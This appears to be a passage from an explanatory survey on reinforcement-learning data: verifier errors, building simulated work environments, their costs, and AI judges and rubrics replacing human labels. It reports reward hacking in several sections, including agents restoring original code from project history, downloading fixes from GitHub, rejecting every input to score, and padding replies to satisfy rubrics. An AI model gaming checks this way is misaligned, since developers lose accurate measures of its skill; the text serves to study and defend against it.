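A checker can falsely accept a response when the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. Among the hardest AIME problems that Yue and colleagues could assess, the RL-trained model answered six correctly but had no correct reasoning for two of them. Using another model as the checker avoids some false rejections but allows other errors. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which superficial cues or particular trigger words were enough to make a model accept an answer.

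The harm from each kind of error depends on the pass rate. Suppose a script wrongly accepts 2% of bad formulas and wrongly rejects 2% of good ones:

| True pass rate | Accepted attempts that are wrong | Rejected attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 0.04% |
| 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 98% | 0.04% | 50% |

A checker that is right 98% of the time is good enough for a task of medium difficulty, but on a task with a 2% pass rate, half of the attempts it rewards are wrong. GRPO makes this worse because it gives a lone accepted attempt in a group of eight an advantage of +2.65, whether or not it is correct. False acceptances therefore do the most damage on hard tasks, which are the ones developers with strong models want.

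False rejections matter most on easy tasks. If a model has mastered a task, an occasional false rejection makes the results look mixed, so dynamic sampling keeps the task in the batch. The model then learns to avoid correct answers. Dropping tasks at a pass rate of about 70%, as one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested, also reduces this problem.

A faulty reference answer is harder to detect, because it can make an easy task look impossible. If the price list behind the script is out of date, every correct formula fails and the pass rate is zero. The developer may keep the item as a hard task or discard it as too hard, when only the price needed correcting. Finding the fault requires somebody who can solve the task independently, so even automatically checked data needs some skilled human work.

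During training, a model also learns to exploit errors in a check. If it can pass the test either by repairing the formula or by pasting in the expected prices, RL will make pasting more common. This is called reward hacking, and it becomes a bigger problem when the model has to complete a whole piece of office work instead of giving a single answer.

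## Building simulated workplaces for agents

A model that has to do office work needs to practise in an environment, a software setting where it can open files, change them and see the results. Vendors charge hundreds or thousands of dollars for a single task. Models can now turn public code and forum posts into environments for far less. With either method, the hardest part is making sure that a model can get a high score only by doing the work.

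### What an environment contains

Every environment needs a starting state, a set of actions the model may take, a task, and a verifier, which builders usually call a grader. The table shows these parts for two common kinds of work.

| Part | Spreadsheet task | Software repair task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A workbook with a broken lookup formula | A program's source code with a bug in it |
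| Allowed actions | Read cells, fill in formulas, delete rows, run Python | Read and edit files, run commands |
| Task | A request to correct the prices | A report of what the program does wrong |
| Verifier | Recalculates the workbook and compares cells with a correct copy | Runs the program's tests |

Every rollout has to start from the same state. If 64 rollouts shared one workbook, they would overwrite each other's changes, so each gets its own copy. This takes a lot of infrastructure at scale. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that training the model required millions of these isolated workspaces at once.

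A copy of an application can support hundreds of tasks, according to Barber and Denain. A coding environment often has only one task, because preparing another copy of source code takes little work.

### From a forum post to a spreadsheet task

Chi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Spreadsheet-RL*, built tasks from complaints much like the office worker's. They collected 18,855 discussions posted on ExcelForum since the start of 2024, looking for those with an attached workbook and replies that might contain a solution. A coding agent such as Claude Code read each discussion, made the edits in Excel and saved the result as the reference workbook. Software then removed cases that produced errors or failed other checks, leaving 5,928 tasks, fewer than one for every three discussions. The team used no experts, but it relied on forum users who had already asked the questions and worked out many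 of the answers.

During a rollout, the model inspects part of the workbook, makes an edit and checks the result. At first it had to write Python for nearly every edit, and it often got spreadsheet details wrong. In one attempt to change a VLOOKUP formula in 56 rows, it mishandled the formula's quotation marks. The team added a tool that takes the formula for the top cell and adjusts the cell references down the column. When the model finishes, the verifier recalculates the workbook in Excel, rounds numbers to two decimal places and compares the relevant cells with the reference. The reward is 1 if they all match and 0 otherwise.

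| Qwen model with 4 billion parameters | Share of test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Basic setup | 12.0% |
| With instructions for working on spreadsheets | 15.6% |
| With more spreadsheet tools as well | 19.3% |
| After RL | 23.4% |

Better instructions and tools added 7.3 points, and training added 4.1. On a separate set of professional tasks, the model scored 8.4% before training and 17.2% after. Most of that gain came from finance tasks, while its score on real-estate tasks stayed at 1.1%.

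The average reward in the first training steps was about 0.21, so the tasks overall were neither trivial nor impossible, though the agent could still have failed many of them every time.

A verifier that compares values can't distinguish a working formula from a pasted number. In a rollout that Chi and colleagues present as a successful example, the model reads 15100 on one sheet and writes that number on another. This satisfies the request as worded, but the second sheet won't update if the first one changes. A stricter verifier for the office worker's price lookup would change some prices, recalculate, and check whether the results changed.

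### From a working program to a repair task

Builders of software tasks can start with a program that works and break it. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, did this with 128 popular Python packages:

1. An agent installs the package and runs its existing tests. A person checks the installation instructions, which takes about seven minutes per package.
2. A model or a simple program introduces a bug, for instance by removing a condition or undoing an old improvement.
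3. Software runs the tests again and keeps the bug only if a test that used to pass now fails.
4. A model writes a bug report from the change, a failing test and the test output.

Suppose a price-lookup program is supposed to require an exact name match, but a bug makes it accept the nearest name. A test that looks up "bolt" gets the price of "bolt cutter". The model receives a report of wrong prices and has to fix the code so that the tests pass.

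About half of the candidate bugs broke a test, which gave 50,137 tasks. Making them took one researcher about 20 hours and cost $1,360 excluding labour, or less than three cents per task. The $1,360 covers bug reports for only 10,000 of the tasks, and writing the rest at the same price per report would have added about $1,000.

Yang and colleagues had strong models, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempt 8,686 of the tasks to see which were solvable. The models succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts. The team kept at most three solutions per task because tasks that were solved repeatedly made poor training data. Supervised fine-tuning on the remaining 5,016 runs raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, from 6.8% to 40.2%. This was distillation, so the gain reflects the stronger models' skill as well as the tasks.

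The kind of bug also seemed to matter. In a test with a smaller model, training on bugs made by undoing real code changes gave a score of 9.2%, compared with 5.7% for bugs a model deliberately added to existing functions. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a successor that takes its tasks from real past fixes.

Other builders create environments from real bug reports and the fixes that programmers made. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek accepted such an environment only if applying the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no other tests. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a looser check, based only on whether the test command finished without an error, can approve environments that never run the intended tests.

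Builders also have to hide the correct code from the model, since a software project's record of past versions may contain it. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026, *Avalon-M1*) found, while training a model to work in teams, that one standard command displayed the bug in the SWE-smith tasks and another restored the original code. A model that ran the second command would pass every test without repairing anything. The KAT-Coder team deletes the version history before training.

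### What environments and tasks cost

Tasks for office software are more expensive, because there is usually no existing set of tests and somebody has to build a copy of the software. Barber and Denain's 18 interviewees gave a picture of prices in early 2026:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | up to $20,000 |
| A simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
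| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

The website price comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the $300,000 figure comes from a single interviewee. Two founders of environment companies independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as one that lets the vendor sell the same material to other developers.

If a developer bought a $300,000 copy of an application and 300 tasks at $1,000 each, the total would be $600,000, or $2,000 per task. Buying more tasks for the same application would lower the average cost, but never below the $1,000 price of each task. Contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

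The interviewees named quality control at scale as the main constraint. One founder said finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Contractors may use chatbots, and a task may be impossible or have a solution its author never considered. A researcher at an AI developer complained that "everyone" uses AI to quickly generate buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

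Checking tasks takes a lot of work, even when a benchmark has already been published. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks, using 404 hours of engineers' time, or about 50 minutes for each faulty task (Rajan, 2026, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*).

### Whether computing costs justify expensive tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that developers should pay thousands of dollars per task. They founded Mechanize, which sells RL environments, so they gain if developers agree. Their estimate of the computing power that each task uses is simple:

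- One rollout of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million costs $7.50.
- Sixty-four rollouts cost $480.
- Using the task in five training runs costs $2,400.

This was a forecast for about a year ahead. When they published it in August 2025, they estimated that a typical rollout used 100,000 tokens, which comes to $480 over the five runs.

The estimate matters because a developer pays for the computing whether the task is good or bad. Suppose the choice is between a task that costs $100 and a better one that costs $1,000:

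| Computing per task | Total with the $100 task | Total with the $1,000 task | How much more the better task must teach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $150 | $1,050 | 7 times as much |
| $480 | $580 | $1,480 | 2.6 times as much |
| $2,400 | $2,500 | $3,400 | 1.4 times as much |

So the more computing each task uses, the easier it is to justify a high price for it. That reasoning is sound, but the $2,400 estimate is less certain. It uses the price customers paid for Grok 4, because a developer could have sold them the same computing power. A developer with a cheaper model or spare capacity would give up less revenue. With 16 rollouts, as in DAPO, instead of 64, the total falls to $600.

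The argument also assumes that a higher price buys a better task. Erdil and colleagues predicted that developers would move away from automatically generated tasks, but several have since invested heavily in generating them. The researchers' own arithmetic partly supports that choice, because if a task uses $2,400 of computing, it makes sense to spend a fair amount on automated checks that weed out bad tasks.

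### Having models build the environments

For *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an agent built environments for general office and household tasks. It started with a category such as travel planning, collected data from the web into a database, and wrote small tools for searching the database. It then wrote an easy task, a solution and a verifier. The solution could use only the tools, and if the verifier rejected it, the agent revised the solution or the verifier. The agent then made the task harder, step by step.

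One finished task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the second night's hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, and further conditions apply to ratings and ticket prices. Finding a plan that meets every condition is hard, but a short program can check whether a given plan does.

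DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. These tasks made up about 5% of the agent tasks in its RL collection. Most of the others used real search engines or code.

In a sample of 50 generated tasks, an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% on the first try and 26% within four tries. If every task had a 12% pass rate, four tries would have solved 40%. The difficulty was therefore uneven, with many tasks that this model almost never solved. Requiring only one success in 100 tries is a loose filter, and tasks that barely pass it would rarely produce both successes and failures in a small group of rollouts.

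RL on the generated tasks alone still substantially improved scores on three separate tests of tool use, while RL on only code and search tasks did not. This is good evidence that a model can learn skills from generated environments that are useful for other work.

Coding environments are easier to generate in bulk because projects come with tests. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. Builders also save money by sharing environments between tasks. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) describes setting up at most ten per project and reusing them for other changes made under similar conditions.

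### Simulated tools and users

Many tasks involve booking systems, customer records or other services that a developer can't let an untrained model use thousands of times. A language model can simulate the service instead, reading the agent's request and writing the reply the real tool would have given. *SynthTools* (2025) describes a collection of 73,883 such tools in 6,800 environments, with 79,925 tasks.

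A language model is a flexible simulator, but it may show a cancelled order as still active three steps later. A program with a database records such changes more reliably. *Agent World Model* (2026) takes that approach, with 1,000 generated environments covering shopping, finance, travel and other subjects.

Generated tasks can also be impossible to complete. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a way to avoid many impossible tasks by first working out which tools supply information that others need. For example, a customer search might return the customer number that another tool needs to list that customer's orders. Software then creates tasks by following these links, so no task can require a tool that doesn't exist or information that no tool supplies. Some of the requests are based on O*NET, a US government database of what people do in different occupations.

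A simulated user needs limits on what it knows. In *EnvFactory* (2026), a model plays the user, working from a scenario, the conversation so far and the state of the database. The system withholds internal details such as computer-generated record numbers, because a real customer couldn't recite them. Without this restriction, the agent could learn to ask customers for information that it should look up.

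### How much human work remains

The newest systems automate most of the steps that people used to do. RepoFactory, the system in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), gives a model a written description of an open-source project and asks it to build the whole thing from scratch. An agent prepares each environment and then tries to make it more demanding, guided by this score:

Q = A × C × S

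*A* is 1 if the original project gets full marks and the untouched workspace gets zero. Otherwise it is 0, and so is the whole score. *C* measures how far the project's functions depend on each other, and *S* measures its size:

S = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of outside packages) − 2

A project with 4,200 lines and five outside packages has an *S* of 3.62 + 0.78 − 2, or 2.40. The agent revises the project, the description and the tests for up to 12 rounds. Calculating *Q* takes little computing power, because no model has to attempt the task. It is a crude measure of difficulty, but the strong model later fully solved 23.0% of the tasks in the fifth of environments with the smallest *S* and 13.4% in the fifth with the largest.

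That model, Qwen3.8-Max, attempted each of the 10,159 environments five times. Only 5,577 produced runs good enough to keep. Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on these runs raised its score for building whole projects from 23.8 to 46.4. Without the rounds of revision, the score was 41.3. Gains on four other tests ranged from 1.3 to 6.8 points.

RepoFactory needs little new human labour because it reuses work that programmers have already done. Its environments contain 2.09 million tests, most of them written by the programmers of the original projects. Accountants and sales clerks haven't produced a comparable collection of tests for their own work.

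*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes one way to cover office work without such a record. Several agents follow a shared plan to create imitation software, write files and fill databases, and they fix any inconsistencies. Another agent explores the result and writes tasks and rubrics, starting from a survey of common professional tasks. This method has produced thousands of environments. But a generated office will contain conflicting price lists only if a model or a person thought of that problem.

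DeepSeek collected real problems for V4.1-Flash from employees and outside partners, who used the model in their daily jobs and voluntarily shared records of what happened. Agents then built imitations of the tools used in that work and turned the model's failures into new tasks. For coding tasks, separate agents design the task, set up the software, attempt the task, inspect the attempts and repair faults. DeepSeek also trains the model to write better tasks by rewarding difficulty and correctness.

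*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to better data and environments, because the training methods were standard. It doesn't give separate results for each part of the process, so it is hard to tell how much of the gains came from the employees' records and how much from generation. But a major developer now treats building environments as its main work in post-training, and has automated most of that work.

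### Reward hacking as a fault in the data

If a model can hack an environment's reward, the environment is faulty data, because its verifier rewards something other than completing the task. Random wrong labels may average out over many examples, but these errors don't, because the verifier consistently rewards the same trick.

Zarov and colleagues found that agents could cheat in an environment where the task was to write a graphics driver. Part of the driver's job was to accept valid graphics programs and reject faulty ones, but rejection was the right answer in 93% of the visible tests of this step. The three highest-scoring attempts scored between 0.71 and 0.76, and about 80% of each score came from drivers that rejected every program. The best honest driver scored only 0.37, so training on these scores would have made honest attempts less likely.

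The remedy is to change the scoring. Zarov and colleagues use Youden's *J*, among other measures, for such problems. It is the share of valid items accepted plus the share of faulty items rejected, minus 1. A driver that rejects everything scores 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, however many of the tests are faulty.

They trained on 147 environments, including several well-known public ones, and audited them every one to three days. Each audit covered between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts. Software looked for signs such as many attempts with exactly the same score, which often means a constant answer is earning points. It also searched for commands that read the verifier's files or downloaded code. For the three best attempts in each environment, the team reconstructed what the model had built and checked what it did. The audits led to 305 fixes in 114 environments. The table lists some of the faults, and an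 environment can appear in more than one row.

| Fault | Environments fixed |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages gave away part of the answer | 60 |
| Crashes or technical limits ended attempts | 49 |
| The scoring was wrong or the task was broken | 34 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| The model's program used an existing one instead of doing the work | 15 |
| The model could find the solution in files, project history or online | 14 |

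When the team blocked one trick, the model often switched to another. After they removed the project history from one set of coding tasks, agents downloaded the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 attempts. Those attempts scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest, so the overall average greatly overstated the model's programming skill.

Outside audits suggest that such faults are common. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, when told to cheat on 1,860 tasks done in a computer terminal, succeeded on 409 of them (22%).

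Models cheat less when nobody asks them to, but some cheating still gets into training data. Rajan examined 873 of the successful runs that Yang and colleagues used for training, and compared each repair with the correct one by running both. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of the repairs to be wrong even though they had passed the tests. One of these repairs detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a stored table. Other model reviewers gave somewhat different totals, and no person checked the verdicts.

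Having a model write stricter tests only partly solves the problem. When Rajan tried this on benchmark tasks, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct repair. That mistake is easy to catch by running each new test on the correct repair, but only where a correct repair exists.

A verifier that works for one model may also fail for the next. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing repair that behaved differently from the correct one in 22.4% of cases, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8%. Some of those differences were harmless. The figures were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences in situations that the bug report described. Builders therefore have to recheck old environments for each stronger model, even when the tasks are still hard enough to be useful.

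## Replacing human judgements of answers

Models can now make many of the judgements that developers used to pay people for, such as which of two correct replies is more helpful or which requests to refuse, and they cost roughly a tenth as much. They are most reliable when somebody has written down what a good answer contains. But the only way to learn what people want is to ask them, so developers still need some human judgements, if only to find where the models go wrong.

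### From comparisons to scores

Developers use comparisons to train a reward model, in which the difference between two replies' scores, r_A and r_B, predicts how often people will prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose reply A repairs the broken lookup formula completely and scores 2.0, while reply B only adds FALSE and scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)) is 0.82, so the reward model predicts that 82 people in 100 will choose A. If a person chooses A, the loss is 0.20, and training pushes the scores slightly further apart. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the scores closer together, about four and a half times as strongly.

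A single score can't show why people disagree. A score difference of 1.5 between answers A and B could mean that everyone leans towards A, or that 82% of people always want A and 18% always want B. In both cases, the language model learns to write A for everybody.

The formula does not require a person to make the choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes AI feedback as replacing the human probability with a model's. The important questions are then how well the two probabilities match and how any bias affects the model being trained.

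### Written principles in place of labels

The best-known early system came from Anthropic, where Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained a model to avoid harmful replies without asking anyone to label replies as harmful:

1. Crowd workers wrote 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and a model wrote another 140,335.
2. A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt. It then criticised its reply according to one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, and rewrote it. It did this four times.
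3. The team fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten replies, together with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The resulting model wrote two replies to each prompt. Another model read both, along with one of the principles, and estimated the probability that each was better.
5. The team trained a reward model on these 182,831 comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, then used it for RL.

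One principle is to choose the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Labels that recorded the probability of each reply being preferred worked much better than labels that recorded only the preferred reply, because they gave a 60–40 preference less weight than a 95–5 one.

People still contributed a great deal. The researchers wrote the principles, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way, along with worked examples of how to apply them. Crowd workers wrote the original prompts, made all the helpfulness comparisons, and made about 18,000 more comparisons to test the finished models. The model that criticised and rewrote the replies had learned to be helpful from human feedback, and the judging model had learned from human text what counts as harmful.

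Crowd workers found the new model less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because the people who made those labels had picked the more harmless reply, which often meant rewarding an evasive one such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, Anthropic told workers to prefer replies that explained their objections. Some of the improvement therefore reflects new instructions rather than a better judge. But written principles have the advantage that they are easier to revise, since a developer can change a sentence and generate new labels without hiring anybody again.

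With too much training, the model also learned to exploit the judge's preferences. It became harsh towards users and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to hostile prompts. The team rewrote some principles to discourage this.

### Comparing AI labels with human ones

A more direct comparison came from Google. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, showed a large PaLM 2 model pairs of replies, asked it to reason about them, and recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2". They repeated this with the replies in the opposite order and averaged the results, because models tend to favour a particular position. They then trained one small model on these labels and another on human labels. People judged the results:

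| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the model before RL | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to those of the model before RL | 63% | 64% |
| Replies judged harmless | 88% | 76% |

When people compared the two trained models directly, they had no significant preference between them for either summaries or helpful replies. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label cost $0.67.

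They also had a much smaller model label the summaries. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large model. Even so, people preferred the summaries of a model trained on the small model's labels 68% of the time, nearly as often as those of a model trained on the large model's labels. Scattered mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of examples, so the agreement rate alone is a poor measure of how good a set of labels is for training.

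Three papers from 2026 report agreement rates for newer judges. *EUDAIMONIA* tests whether a judge can tell if a reply breaks a stated rule, and *Personalized RewardBench* gives the judge an individual's own criteria. *STATe-of-Thoughts* covers a highly subjective comparison with 288 participants.

| Task | Judge and people agree | People agree with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better summary (Lee and colleagues) | 78% | 73–77% |
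| Spotting a broken rule (*EUDAIMONIA*) | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Applying a person's own criteria (*Personalized RewardBench*) | 97.5% | not reported |
| Making a subjective choice (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | 72.0%, against the majority | 56.0% |

In two of these rows, the comparison favors the judge. Lee and colleagues tested theirs only on summaries where the human annotator had been confident, while the 73–77% estimate covers the whole dataset. In the last row, the judge's choices are compared with a majority vote, which removes much of the noise in individual choices. If people split 67 to 33 on every question, two random people would agree only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²), but a perfect judge would match the majority every time. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) warns against the same comparison in its own results. *STATe-of-Thoughts*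 uses a fairer test that leaves out one person at a time. In 84.1% of cases, the judge matched the remaining people at least as well as the excluded person did.

Agreement was highest when the judge knew what people were looking for. In *Personalized RewardBench*, people scored the better replies 0.97 out of 1 on average and the worse ones 0.12, so the choice was easy once the criteria were known. Finding out what someone wants may be harder than judging whether a reply provides it.

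### Sending only the hard cases to people

A developer can also let a model make most comparisons and ask people about the rest. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label every pair of answers, then trained a reward model on its labels. A label is probably right if the reward model's scores strongly support it, and the system reverses any label they strongly contradict. People check the pairs where the scores contradict the label less strongly or are nearly equal. The system gives these human labels extra weight, drops doubtful AI labels, retrains the reward model and repeats the process.

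On a set of chatbot conversations, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6%, measured against people's recorded choices on separate pairs. Without human labels, repeating the process barely helped. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred replies from models trained on each set of labels to replies from the starting model.

| Labels | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
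|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the mixed labels beat fully human ones because their method discards noisy human choices. GPT-4o's labels alone did worst, so a shared preference between GPT-4o and the AI judge is a possible but weak alternative explanation.

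At Lee and colleagues' prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $67,000 to label with people and $6,000 with a model. If a model labeled everything and people relabeled 6%, the total would be about $10,000.

Another way to find hard cases is to look for disagreement among several models. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) tests this on grammar corrections. When three AI judges were unanimous, their choice matched the human consensus in 77.4% of cases, compared with 57.9% when they split two to one.

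But unanimous judges can all be wrong. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the five best of 12 judges agreed in 8.9% of comparisons on a verdict that the human annotator had rejected. Sending people only the cases where judges disagree would miss all of these. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading judges from different companies on a standard test. With an average correlation of ρ, *n* judges give roughly *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent opinions, so six such judges give about 1.9. Adding five open-weight judges raised the figure to 3.8, because their mistakes were less similar to those of the leading models.

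Adding judges also can't make up for preferences that none of them has learned. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in chatbot replies, found that one small model trained on human preferences was more accurate than a vote among eight judges without that training.

### Rubrics as rewards

Comparisons require a new human judgement for every pair of replies. Experts can instead write a rubric once, and a model can then apply it to every reply during RL. Many experts now write rubrics for data vendors.

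Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this at Scale AI in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Their simplest reward is the total weight of the criteria a reply meets, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and criteria for avoiding pitfalls 0.9.

In the rubric for the office worker's quotes, using the current price list might be essential, repairing the formula and warning about the two lists important, and giving an unsupported price a pitfall. A reply that repairs the formula but uses last year's list without saying so would earn 0.7 for the repair and 0.9 for avoiding the pitfall, out of a possible 3.3, for a score of 0.48.

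In their experiments, they got better results when they showed the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single mark from 1 to 10. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 medical prompts and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
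| RL with a mark from 1 to 10 and no rubric | 23.9% |
| RL with a mark based on a reference answer | 31.7% |
| RL with model-written rubrics, no reference answers | 32.0% |
| RL with human-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| RL with model-written rubrics based on reference answers | 35.9% |

The model-written rubrics were as good as the physicians' when the model could see a good answer first. Experts may therefore be able to supply or approve one answer and leave the list of criteria to a model. These scores should be read with some caution, because GPT-4o-mini provided the training rewards and graded the results, so the trained model could have benefited from the grader's mistakes. In a separate experiment, rubrics improved results by up to 7% on the science test GPQA, whose answers don't depend on a judge's opinion.

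In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used a small amount of expert grading to guide the scoring of a much larger set of answers. They work at the investment company Vanguard and wanted to train a model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The team turned the explanations into four criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and checked a judge model's scores against expert grades they had held back. The judge could then apply the rubric to about 630,000 rewrites, eight for each of 79,000 training questions.

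The team combined the rubric with an automatic score for the documents found. Attempts at the same question received different rewards in 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% when the reward was simply pass or fail, so the model could learn from far more questions. Search results improved by up to about 6%. The automatic score was graded rather than pass or fail, so these gains can't all be attributed to the experts' criteria. The team ran the experiment on general-knowledge questions, so the results are weak evidence of how the rubric would work on financial documents.

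### How rubric rewards go wrong

Rubrics are also open to reward hacking, partly because judges make mistakes in applying them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, by having three leading models check the criteria that each judge had just begun to count as met. In medicine, the three models unanimously rejected 39% of GPT-4o-mini's newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A common error was to accept a reply that met only half of a two-part criterion.

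Better judges can't make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three leading models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the model from before training on 78.4% of prompts when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's replies had gained 1.07 points for completeness, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

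About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a reply for including something. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be padded or misleading. A model that keeps adding relevant-sounding material will therefore raise its score. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the weights would fix this. Their reviewers were also models, so people might weigh completeness against length differently.

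*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing exploitable rubric criteria before training, and describes another method that hides a random part of the rubric at each step. Li and colleagues argue that developers should publish the judge, its instructions and its rubric as part of the dataset, because otherwise nobody can tell whether an improvement is general or appears only in a particular judge's scores.

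### Consistent and still wrong

A proof checker can be right even when every mathematician who looked at the proof was wrong, but an AI judge of preferences can't be right when everyone disagrees with it, because the developer wants it to match people's judgement. Even if the judge gives an answer the same verdict every time, it may be repeating a mistake. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to those of a human panel.

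Manning's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. Bias can do more harm than noise. Suppose people prefer the shorter of two correct replies 60% of the time. If annotators record the wrong choice in 30% of cases, short replies still win 54% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3), and the reward model learns the right preference, though too weakly. If an AI judge instead favours long replies 60% of the time, the reward model learns the opposite preference, and more labels from that judge won't correct it.

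Mikhailov and colleagues measured several such biases on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. Their 12 judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Length is the most familiar bias. Judges chose the longer reply in 64.9% of comparisons, and people in 60.2%. In judgements of overall quality, this gap disappeared when the replies were of similar length and grew to 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise replies, while most other judges preferred long ones. Models trained with different judges could therefore learn quite different habits.

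Judges also tend to favour replies from related models. In nine of 12 combinations, this preference was between 5 and 11 percentage points, after allowing for how people and other judges rated the same replies. It was strongest in ratings of overall quality and of how natural the text sounded, where style counts most. Some research suggests that judges favour text that seems familiar, whoever wrote it. If so, choosing a judge from another company helps only partly.

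The effect of the order of the replies is easier to correct. Lee and colleagues did this by asking the judge twice, once in each order. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the replies, judges kept their verdicts only 64.8% of the time on average, though Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 kept theirs about 87% of the time.

The judges also picked a winner on safety much more often than the human annotators, who called 94.6% of pairs equally safe. Partly for this reason, only Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 68.8% accuracy, beat a baseline that always gives the most common human answer for each language and criterion, which scored 66.0%.

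Reading a judge's explanation doesn't reliably expose its mistakes, because the explanation can argue coherently for the wrong choice. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people the explanations without the replies and asked which reply each one supported. When the judge had been wrong, readers inferred its wrong verdict from 87% of the explanations and the correct verdict from only 2%.

### Languages with little data

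A judge's average score can hide very poor results in a single language. On safety in Yoruba, a West African language with tens of millions of speakers, three of the 12 judges were right only 6% of the time, because they almost always picked a winner where the annotators saw no difference. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than always giving the most common answer.

The tools for checking judges also worked badly in Yoruba. Mikhailov and colleagues used software to infer which reply an explanation favoured. When people had written the explanations, the software identified the writer's choice only 56% of the time in Yoruba, compared with 81% to 88% in the other six languages.

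The judges agreed with people most in Hindi, not English, so a shortage of text isn't the only explanation for differences between languages. The annotators themselves probably explain some of the variation. Only 15 people covered all seven languages, and they called two replies equally natural in 95.1% of French comparisons but 2.5% of Hindi ones. French and Hindi speakers surely don't differ that much. A few annotators can't represent a whole culture, and neither can a judge or 16 principles chosen by researchers at one company. Bai and colleagues say that a wider group of people should develop such principles in future.

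### People's mistakes, and help from AI

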